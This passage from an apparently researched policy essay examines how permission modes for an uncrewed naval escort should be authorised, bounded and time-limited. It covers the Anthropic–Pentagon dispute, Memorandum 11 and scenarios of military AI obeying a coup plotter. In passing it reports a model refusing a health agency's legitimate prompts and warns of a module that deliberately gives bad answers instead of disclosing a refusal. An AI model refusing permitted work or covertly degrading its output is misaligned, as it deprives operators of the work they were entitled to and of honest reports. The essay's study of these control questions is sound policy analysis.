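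The argument works well for an officer who understood the mode. It is less convincing when the officer could not have predicted what the module would do. A thermostat's owner at least knows that it will only change the temperature. Boardman and McNeish call an arrangement "nominal human control" when a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little real influence. Such a person can become a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame. The commander in The Cove's scenario is close to this position, with ninety seconds to judge a recommendation from a partner's model that the commander neither built nor reviewed.

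Existing military law fits part of the problem. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, superiors can be responsible for subordinates' crimes if they knew about them, or had information that should have let them conclude what was happening, and did not do what they could to prevent it. A machine is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the rule does not apply directly. But a commander who has read reports that the strike module confuses ferries with warships, and still switches the system to strike mode near a ferry route, would have a very weak defence.

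For the escort, whoever raises the permission should answer for the choice of mode, time and place. If the vessel enters defend mode by itself on a listed event, the commander who listed that event should answer for it. The two people who approve strike mode are each fully responsible for their own approval, since splitting the responsibility would encourage each to rely on the other. Someone who wrongly leaves defend mode should also answer for it, because if a navy investigates only decisions to raise the permission, its officers will learn that leaving the convoy undefended is safest for their careers.

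The log already holds module versions. It can also help assign responsibility fairly if it records what each person knew at the time of the switch, including the reason given, the legal advice and the warnings on the screen. Suppose a vessel's strike module mistook a ferry for a warship, and the supplier had replaced that module a week earlier without anyone telling the commander. The commander would still answer for sending the vessel into those waters, but whoever approved the new version would have to explain the module's error.

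## The powers of suppliers, governments and legislatures over modes

The officers with switching authority over the escort can choose only among the modes that more powerful people allow. The company that trained the strike module may forbid certain uses of it. The government may keep strike mode locked in home waters, and the legislature may outlaw the mode or refuse to pay for it.

### How a supplier can shape a mode

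A company can influence how a customer uses its model in four ways.

| Means | How it works | What the escort's operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | A contract forbids certain uses | Nothing, because the mode works even if its use breaks the contract |
| Trained refusal | Training makes the model decline certain tasks | The module proposes no target, with or without an explanation |
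| Update | A new version behaves differently from the old one | Perhaps nothing until the difference matters |
| Remote shut-off | The model runs on the company's computers, or stops without a regular licence signal | The mode stops working |

A supplier's power to update or shut off a model depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts the model in its own data centre can change or withdraw it at any time. The company can do neither if the navy keeps its own copy on board, the copy runs without a licence signal, and the navy loads only versions it has approved. The company can still stop supplying new versions, and the old one will then become less effective as the enemy changes its ships and decoys.

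A trained refusal is part of the model, so the navy can't remove it by cutting the connection. It is also hard to tell from a fault. If the strike module proposes no attack on a tanker, the company may have trained it to spare tankers, or it may have failed to recognise this one. The purchase contract should therefore require the module to report each refusal as a refusal, so that the operator knows a person must now decide. A module that gives a deliberately bad answer instead of reporting a refusal is dangerous in any mode, however good the company's reasons.

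Anthropic sold its language model, Claude, in versions that combined these means differently. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version has trained behaviour, live safeguards that can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was only a contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and Anthropic could not directly see what the department did with the model. If the Pentagon had connected Claude Gov to a weapon, only the contract and any limits the model had learned in training would have restricted that use.

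The same order describes a customer that got the wrong version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests malice. But a vessel under attack, unlike a public health office, could not wait for a fix.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

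The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War wanted Claude for a new internal platform and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. The company agreed to drop all but two, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

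On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label that keeps a company's products out of defence work. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

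In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, provisionally in March and in a final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing, and had gone beyond the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government initially claimed that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models, but backed away from that claim during the case. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

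The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., handled the other designation, which rests on a broader 2018 procurement law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. In the opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, even without a bad motive. Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in this law means deceptive and subversive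 action, not openly enforcing a restriction.

The two rulings concern different laws, so neither cancels the other. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many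 to base a forecast on.

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders must be able to rely on a mode once they have planned around it. If a supplier reserves the right to decide which lawful uses are acceptable, a commander cannot know which tasks the next version will not perform. In support, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that it raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software, while Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but have no such power over a company that decides what their armed forces may do.

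Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. The company stated its limits openly and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A navy needs its suppliers to be this frank about which modes a model is unfit for, and they may keep quiet if a company can lose all its defence business for raising such doubts. But Anthropic based its judgment of Claude on its own training and testing, and neither court had to decide whether that judgment was correct.

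The Pentagon's worry about future versions is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of trained models, so replacing one company with another does little to address it. For the escort, the navy would do better to hold its own copy of each module, test every new version and keep the old one until the new one passes.

### What Memorandum 11 requires of suppliers

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were in progress, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which made much of the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House told the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the condition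 about knowledge and approval applies to all three or only to modification. If it applies only to modification, a company may not hold a shut-off switch even if the government has agreed to it.

The rule covers what a company can do as well as what it promises. If the escort's supplier has a shut-off switch and signs a clause promising not to use it, a disgruntled employee or a foreign hacker might still find the switch, so removing it protects against this better than the clause does. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The memorandum does not define such a pattern. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

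The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Neither definition specifies who should steer or how quickly errors must be corrected. A vessel that any lieutenant could put into strike mode would be steerable. It would arguably be controllable too if the navy read its log each morning and retrained the module after every mistake, even though that would be too late to prevent a mistaken strike on a ferry.

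The memorandum prohibits a supplier from keeping a switch that works against the government's wishes. It does not clearly settle whether a company may train refusals into a model before delivery and disclose them. The government would know about those refusals and nobody would modify the system afterwards, but they would still prevent some uses. Approval of updates is also a limited safeguard, because tests can miss the side effects of further training, and an official can therefore approve a new version without knowing everything that changed.

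The memorandum does not specify who within the government may switch a system into a mode that uses force, but it does require lawful use and respect for civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses such assurances as "lip service". Even if they are sincere, it is unclear what would happen if the person at the top of the chain of command gave an unlawful order.

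### Soldiers who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines that possibility. They argue that even dictators need other people to serve as soldiers and run the ministries. A leader who wants to seize power illegally must persuade enough soldiers to take part and the rest not to intervene. If AI systems replace the soldiers and obey one person, that leader no longer has to persuade anyone. The leader also would not need to control the whole force, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other units from intervening.

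In one scenario, a military under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders, even though no engineer set out to build them for a coup.

Human soldiers are an unreliable check on the abuse of military power, but a plotter who cannot be sure they will obey has a reason not to attempt a coup. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in June 1989, troops fired on the crowds.

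Forethought's argument rests on scenarios rather than cases, and it concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. But uncrewed vessels reduce the number of people a plotter needs well before AI becomes that capable. As an illustration, suppose fifty patrol ships carry forty sailors each. Anyone who wanted to turn them against their own capital would need the help, or at least the silence, of many of those 2,000 people. Fifty uncrewed escorts in strike mode would need a handful of operators and two approvals each, perhaps from the same two officers.

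Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that military AI should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They say governments should buy it from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. They also recommend that independent groups attack the models to find weaknesses, and that auditors search the models, their training data and the training code for secret loyalties. They want a company's security to be strong enough to stop its own senior executives from inserting such a loyalty.

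Forethought also wants suppliers to write rules against coups into government contracts, and it values technically enforced terms of service because a leader cannot remove them alone. Memorandum 11 weighs against such enforcement, since a company that can technically enforce its terms can prevent the use of a system. But Forethought also regards the heads of AI companies as possible plotters, and a company with a hidden switch in every escort vessel would be well placed to disarm a navy. The memorandum reduces that danger but also makes it harder for a supplier to restrain a president.

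### Keys held by several institutions

If companies are not allowed to control the switch, several public institutions could share control of it. For the escort, a rule could keep strike mode locked within 200 nautical miles of the home coast unless two of three bodies, such as naval headquarters, a designated court and a committee of the legislature, agree to unlock it. This is stricter than two-person control because the people who must agree answer to different institutions.

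The navy can enforce the rule by splitting the key to the encrypted strike module. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The engineers draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each institution one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two institutions can combine their points to work out the line and find the 7, but one institution learns nothing about the key from its own point, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same principle with enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

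The method only works if the institutions are independent. A defence ministry, a justice ministry and an intelligence service may all report to the same president, who would then effectively control all three keys. The vessel also needs a new key for every release, because otherwise somebody would permanently hold a working key after the first lawful use.

A plotter could try to bypass the lock by rewriting the gate to remove the rule, or by editing the chart to move the coastline. Changes to either should therefore need approval from the same two institutions. Even then, technicians with the vessel in a dockyard for a month could probably replace the locked parts. But a plotter would still have to involve those technicians, any of whom might refuse or tell others.

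A cap on the number of vessels per release would put Forethought's other rule into practice. If each release covered four vessels, each institution would have to agree thirteen times to unlock fifty escorts, so nobody could unlock them all with one persuasive story about an emergency.

However, locking only the highest mode would miss some domestic abuses. Mass surveillance, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, requires no weapon. An escort in observe mode could record every fishing boat and ferry passenger along the coast and report them to the police. The permission table rates sensing as low in harm, which is true at sea in wartime but much less so at home. A domestic rule should also limit what observe mode may record, how long the navy may keep it and who may receive it.

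### The cost to lawful command

Commanders can reasonably object that most orders are lawful and that every added key gives somebody the power to block them. An enemy could bribe one official, jam one office or attack on a public holiday. If an invasion fleet approached while two of the three institutions were out of contact, the lock would keep the escorts out of strike mode when the country most needed them. Judges may also be reluctant to take on this role. When the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it was wary of "judicial management" of how the department secures AI technology during an active conflict.

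A refusal trained into the model would be harder to justify than a lock. Soldiers must refuse orders that are plainly criminal, but lawyers can argue for weeks about whether a government may use troops at home. The model would have to settle such a question in seconds, using only the messages it had received. An enemy could send it forged reports of a coup to make the fleet stand down. Commanders can at least read a lock's rules in advance and plan around them.

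The delay would also affect fewer cases than the reply implies, because the lock would stop the vessel only from selecting crewed targets by itself near home. Defend mode would need no institutional key because it covers only missiles and uncrewed craft. In track-and-propose mode, an operator could still approve attacks on individual warships in an invasion fleet. A plotter could use that mode too, but would need an operator to approve every attack, and operators can refuse.

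People who stage coups tend to declare emergencies, so an emergency exception should require the consent of somebody outside the executive, perhaps given in advance for a named threat and a fixed area. A small country that fears invasion far more than a coup might reasonably decide that even this is too slow. For a large navy whose likely battles are far from home, a domestic lock on strike mode has little downside and seems worth having.

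### What Congress has proposed

In the United States, only a statute could bind a president to a rule requiring several institutions to unlock a mode, because a president can easily replace a memorandum, as happened when Memorandum 11 replaced its predecessor. Congress has considered rules on military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill, but no version described in public accounts includes such a requirement.

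The most detailed text came from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its draft on 10 June. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains, it largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It would write into law the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Directive 3000.09 already requires, and specify what a system needs to support that judgment:

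- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do the job
- a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that enables manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The escort could satisfy the first requirement with good screens and the second while its radio link works. Manual control is harder to provide once an enemy jams the link, because nobody is aboard to take over. The record of logic is harder still to provide for a trained model. The vessel can save the images, the label and the model's confidence, but these do not explain why the model classified a ferry as a warship.

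The committee's draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Liang finds the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. The draft supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

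The House version is shorter. It requires the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it revises its own directive, but lets the Pentagon decide most of them. The difference matters because the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, but it needs Congress to change a statute.

Neither version had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. They objected to the war in Iran, not to the rules on AI. *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating a final text on 28 November. No agreed version appears to have followed in the first days of December.

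The Senate's separate spending bill was also unfinished. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that it includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The policy bill lapses if the two chambers cannot agree on it before the session ends in early January, and the next Congress then has to start again. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts.

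## Limiting high permission by time and by other bounds

An approval to use strike mode goes out of date. Two people may approve it because an aircraft has just found an enemy squadron nearby and no fishing boats in the area. Three hours later the squadron may have left and a fishing fleet may have arrived, but the gate still allows the vessel to attack. Permission to hunt crewed ships should therefore expire unless somebody renews it. Defend mode needs a different kind of limit, because sailors on the supply ship could die if permission expired during a missile attack.

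### Leases in computing

Computer scientists call a permission that ends at a set time a lease. Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University introduced leases in 1989 for networks in which many computers keep copies of files from a central server. If one user changes a file, the other copies become out of date. The server therefore gave each computer a lease on its copy and would not change the file during the lease without that computer's approval. After the lease ended, the computer had to renew it before using the copy.

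Leases are most useful when a computer crashes or loses its connection, because the server only has to wait until the lease ends. Without a lease, it could wait forever for a reply. Shorter leases reduce this wait but require more renewal messages. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a lease of about ten seconds was a good compromise.

The same reasoning applies to the escort. Suppose a hospital ship needs to cross the strike area and headquarters cannot reach the escort by radio. If the escort has a half-hour lease, headquarters can hold the ship back for half an hour plus a small margin, then send it through without hearing from the escort. If the permission never expired, waiting would not make the crossing safe.

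Network administrators use a similar method called temporary elevated access. An engineer requests administrator rights for one job, gives a reason, and loses those rights after a set time, such as an hour. This shortens the period in which a stolen password or a careless command can do the most damage. If the hour ends halfway through a repair, the engineer can usually ask for more time. Expiry halfway through an attack is harder to deal with, because a missile in flight can't be paused while someone renews the permission.

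### How risk grows with time

Suppose that two ships that are not targets enter the strike area every hour, and that the vessel has a 1% chance of attacking each one by mistake. On these illustrative figures, it makes 0.02 wrong attacks an hour on average. If ships arrive independently at a steady average rate, and the mistakes are independent too, the chance *P* of at least one wrong attack in *T* hours is:

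*P* = 1 − exp(−0.02*T*)

| Time in strike mode | Chance of at least one wrong attack |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1% |
| 2 hours | 4% |
| 8 hours | 15% |
| 24 hours | 38% |

A navy can also set the length of a lease by the risk it will accept. If it accepts a 1% risk per lease, the lease can last half an hour. If traffic triples to six ships an hour, the navy has to shorten the lease to ten minutes to keep the risk at 1%.

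But sixteen consecutive half-hour leases cover the same eight hours as one long lease, and the total chance of a wrong attack is still 15%. Renewals reduce the risk only if somebody checks the situation each time and sometimes refuses to renew.

Suppose a fishing fleet arrives an hour into the mission, just after a renewal, and raises the number of boats entering the area from two an hour to 20. Under an eight-hour lease, the vessel meets about 142 boats, and the chance of a wrong attack rises to 76%. Under half-hour leases, the approvers can see the fleet at the next renewal and refuse to extend the lease. By then the vessel has met about 12 boats, and the chance of a wrong attack is 11%. That is still high, because even a short lease leaves the vessel free to attack until the next check.

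The weakest assumption in this model is that the error rate stays at 1%. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that targeting models can get much worse in surroundings unlike those they were trained in, and that people may not notice. Their example is a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If unfamiliar waters raised the escort's error rate to 5%, the chance of a wrong attack would be about 5% in half an hour and 55% in eight hours.

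Mistakes also tend to repeat. A model that takes a certain ferry for a warship will probably do so on every crossing, so the average could understate the danger from one ferry on an hourly timetable. The formula also excludes ships already in the area at the start, and it doesn't distinguish one wrong attack from five. It omits the benefit of strike mode as well, so it isn't enough to decide whether a longer lease is worth the risk.

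### From approval to expiry

The length of a lease should depend partly on how quickly the approvers' information goes out of date. Before approving strike mode, headquarters can search the area and a belt of sea around it for civilian ships. A ship moving at 10 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in half an hour, so if a belt that wide is empty, no ship at that speed can reach the area before a half-hour lease ends. An eight-hour lease would need a belt 288 kilometres wide, which few navies could search. Fast ferries require a wider belt or a shorter lease.

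The gate should keep the time itself, because a behaviour module that could change the clock could extend its own permission. It should count elapsed seconds on its own hardware, since an enemy can fake satellite time signals. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a second in eight hours, so accuracy is a smaller problem than restarts. If a restart sets the counter back to zero, a fault can renew the lease, so the gate should treat any strike lease as over after a restart. Gray and Cheriton noted that a lease becomes unsafe if its holder's clock runs slow, whereas a fast clock only wastes time. A gate with two clocks should therefore end the lease as soon as either clock reaches the time limit.

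The count should also start before the approval arrives, because otherwise an enemy who could delay the message could delay the start of the lease. The vessel can send headquarters a random number, start counting at once, and accept the approval only if the signed message contains that number. Any delay on the way then shortens the lease.

Suppose the approvers need five minutes to study a fresh picture of the area, and the vessel may need five attempts, a minute apart, to receive the renewal over a poor radio link. The expiry warning must then come at least ten minutes before the lease ends, which is a third of a half-hour lease.

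If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the attempts are independent, all five fail with probability 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%. Jamming makes this estimate too low, because if one attempt fails, the next probably will too. Suppose an enemy jams the link half the time, and each attempt succeeds 5% of the time with jamming and 75% without it. The average success rate is still 40%, but all five attempts fail about 39% of the time.

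A longer lease would need fewer renewals but expose more ships to mistakes. In strike mode the navy should accept the failed renewals, since it usually loses only a chance to attack. A planned expiry is easier to handle than a sudden loss of the link, because everyone knows when it will come. When the lease expires, the gate blocks new launches and the vessel moves to track-and-propose mode. It can keep following an enemy warship it has found, and an operator who can reach it can still approve an attack on that ship.

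### A missile in flight at expiry

A missile that flies at 250 metres per second takes 160 seconds to cross an area 40 kilometres wide, so it could arrive after the lease that permitted its launch has ended. The simplest rule is for the gate to block any launch that could not reach its target before the lease ends. This makes the longest shots unavailable for the last 160 seconds of the lease. Ordering missiles to abort at expiry would be a weaker rule, because some have no link after launch and a diverted missile may come down near another ship.

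A harder case is when permission lapses between two missiles of one attack. The first may damage a warship, which fires back while the gate blocks the second missile. The gate could allow three more minutes of fire against that ship alone, but by then its crew may be abandoning ship or trying to surrender, so a person should look before the vessel fires again. It would be better for the vessel to begin an attack only if the lease leaves time for both missiles. If it needs a third, it can request an operator's permission.

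Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already requires something close to this. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The clause sets no maximum time, though, so a commander who intended strike mode to run "until further notice" might satisfy it without giving the gate a time limit to enforce.

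### Mines that must become harmless

More than a century ago, governments first wrote expiry rules for weapons that attack by themselves. A contact mine explodes when any ship touches it. The 1907 Hague Convention on such mines (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian) forbids unanchored ones unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless after missing their target.

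The hour starts when control ends, so the person keeps postponing the deadline by staying in control. The rule for anchored mines limits where they can operate, since a mine that breaks loose drifts away from where its owner put it.

The convention applies only if every state in the war has joined it, and *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on its history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war. It also covers only contact mines, so it effectively leaves out modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or sound. The article nevertheless finds that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice.

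The later rules for land mines are more detailed. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, usually called Amended Protocol II, dates from 1996, took effect in December 1998 and had 106 parties by 2025. Its technical annex covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

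An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms if it keeps the mines in a controlled, marked and monitored minefield. A U.S. Senate report lists this rule among American aims for the protocol. The law therefore allows mines to stay active indefinitely if the area is fenced and monitored. The escort's strike area has no fence, so a time limit matters more there.

The mine rules also account for timer failure. If one in ten self-destruct mechanisms fails, the backup has to work 99 times in 100 to meet the final limit of one failure in 1,000. The escort should also have a backup timer, separate from the gate, that cuts power to the launcher unless a signed renewal resets it.

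In 1997 a large majority of states chose to ban anti-personnel mines altogether because they judged that these limits had not dealt with the indiscriminate harm. This suggests that a timer may not be enough to make an indiscriminate weapon acceptable.

### Proposals for autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that applies several such limits to autonomous weapons at once. The legal reason, according to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), is that a person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. The commander therefore has to judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area of operation and at any time while the weapon is active. A larger area or a longer period makes that judgment harder because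 more can change.

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and to places without civilians. It would also limit the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, to the maximum extent feasible. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

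The ICRC's position has become firmer. In 2021, its *Autonomous weapons* gave the restriction to military targets and the exclusion of civilians as examples of possible limits. The 2026 paper presents both as requirements for new rules. Neither list contains a figure for hours, kilometres or shots.

A lease would not be enough to make strike mode acceptable to the ICRC. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, and says these are likely to include weapons that use machine learning. It also argues that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. If a commander learns ten minutes into a lease that a fishing fleet is in the area, the commander must do everything feasible to stop the attack then, rather than wait for the lease to expire. If an operator could feasibly approve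 each attack in track-and-propose mode, and this would reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require that mode instead of strike mode.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that limits set in advance, like other human input at earlier stages, cannot replace control during use, and that autonomous weapons may therefore have to work at human speed. A navy could follow this in strike mode, where an attack can usually wait for a person. Following it in defend mode would remove the reason for having that mode, and Boardman and McNeish's argument for control through bounds set beforehand is more convincing there.

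Governments have not agreed on any of these limits. A group of government experts will develop an instrument during two years of talks agreed in Geneva and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument completed by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

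The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block a stronger result. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening formal negotiations, but the proposal failed. The UN's disarmament chief still called the outcome a "significant achievement", because the path to a binding instrument remains open. But each navy will have to choose its own figures for at least the next two years.

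### Time compared with other bounds

A time limit is only one of the limits in the engagement envelope, meaning the targets, area, time and number of shots within which somebody has approved force. The other limits protect against different mistakes.

| Bound | What it controls | Can the gate check it alone? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How old an approval can get | Yes, with its own clock | A mistake in the first minute |
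| Area | Where the vessel may attack | Yes, unless an enemy fakes its navigation signal | Civilian ships that sail into the area |
| Number of shots | How many attacks the vessel can make | Yes, by counting launches | Whether the first shot is right |
| Target class | What the vessel may attack | No, because it has to recognise the target | Ships that the model misclassifies |
| Required conditions | The circumstances in which the vessel may attack | Partly: it can check a link but not whether civilians are near | Dangers that nobody listed |

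The vessel meets fewer ships in a smaller area. If ships cross the sea evenly in all directions, the number that enter a square area is proportional to its perimeter, so halving each side halves the traffic. The risk per hour in the earlier example would fall from about 2% to 1%, which reduces the total risk as much as halving the time would. Real traffic follows routes, so moving the square ten kilometres away from a ferry route may help more than shrinking it.

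A shot limit does little to prevent the first mistake, but it limits the harm if the mistake is repeated. Suppose a fault makes the model classify every boat in a fleet of 20 as a warship. A half-hour lease may give the vessel time to attack many of them, while a limit of two missiles allows at most two attacks. States have used a limit of this kind before. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, as the ICRC notes, exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each can detect and engage a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. A navy with 50 escorts would also need a limit for the whole group, because two missiles each add up to 100.

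A limit on target class is useful even though the gate cannot check it alone, because some classes are much easier to recognise than others. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the signature of a military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that looks for trucks used by soldiers and could strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. For the escort, "large warships" is a safer class than "armed small boats".

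A required condition can be the most powerful bound, even when it relies on an imperfect model. Suppose the gate suspends all attacks as soon as the model recognises one civilian vessel in the area. The 20 boats of a fishing fleet arrive one after another, and the model mistakes each for a target 1% of the time. Without the condition, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. With it, the chance falls to about 1%, because the model almost always recognises the first boat and attacks are suspended before the other 19 arrive.

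That result depends on the model's mistakes being independent. If the model misclassifies every civilian boat of that type, the condition never takes effect, so the vessel still needs the shot limit. An enemy willing to break the law against using civilians as shields could also keep a fishing boat beside its warships to suspend strike mode, and the navy would then have to approve attacks one by one.

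When permission to attack has several bounds, the first one the vessel reaches should end or suspend it. If the limit is two missiles, for example, the vessel should leave strike mode after firing the second, even if 20 minutes of the lease remain.

### Reflex renewals, patient enemies and long settings

People who renew the same permission every half hour may stop checking what they are renewing. If an approver has a 50% chance of noticing the fishing fleet at each renewal, the fleet stays exposed for two half-hour periods on average. If the chance is only 5%, the average is 20 periods, or ten hours. That is longer than the eight-hour lease that the half-hour leases replaced, so the navy would have the extra work of renewals and almost none of the protection.

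As with target proposals, renewing the permission should take more than pressing a button. The screen could show a fresh, unlabelled picture of the area and ask how many vessels have appeared since the last renewal. "Renew" should never be the preselected answer. After a few renewals, the permission should end, so that two people have to make the case for strike mode again from the beginning. The navy can also count how often crews refuse to renew. If crews have renewed 500 times and never refused, either conditions have been very stable or the crews aren't checking them.

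An enemy who learns the lease length may hide until the lease expires. A warship could wait behind an island for half an hour, then come out when the escort can no longer attack on its own. The radio messages that renew the lease could reveal its timing even if the enemy cannot read them. To hide the timing, headquarters can vary the lease length, for example between 20 and 30 minutes, renew before the last moment, and send dummy messages of the same size at other times. Giving two escorts overlapping leases makes waiting even less useful. In defend mode, waiting must never help the enemy, so missile defence should keep running after the lease expires.

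Crews who choose how long high permission lasts will often pick the longest period available, because it saves work and avoids a lapse at an awkward time. They may also treat the maximum as the recommended setting. Nobody seems to have measured this with weapons, but some participants in the robot study kept the autonomous mode on most of the time, which suggests that convenience matters.

It is better for headquarters to set the acceptable risk and for the planning software to calculate from recent traffic how long high permission lasts. On the earlier figures, two ships an hour would allow 30 minutes and six would allow ten. An officer could always shorten this period but would need a more senior person's approval to lengthen it. The calculation depends on an accurate traffic estimate, and an officer in a hurry might enter one that is too low, so the log should keep the estimate for comparison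 with the traffic the vessel met.

### A limit for strike mode and another for defend mode

The escort's two high-permission modes need different limits because the consequences of expiry are so different. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Bound | Strike mode | Defend mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At most 30 minutes, with up to three renewals | Until the next change of watch, at most four hours |
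| Area | A fixed area 40 kilometres wide, with a searched belt around it | Within 15 kilometres of the supply ship, wherever it goes |
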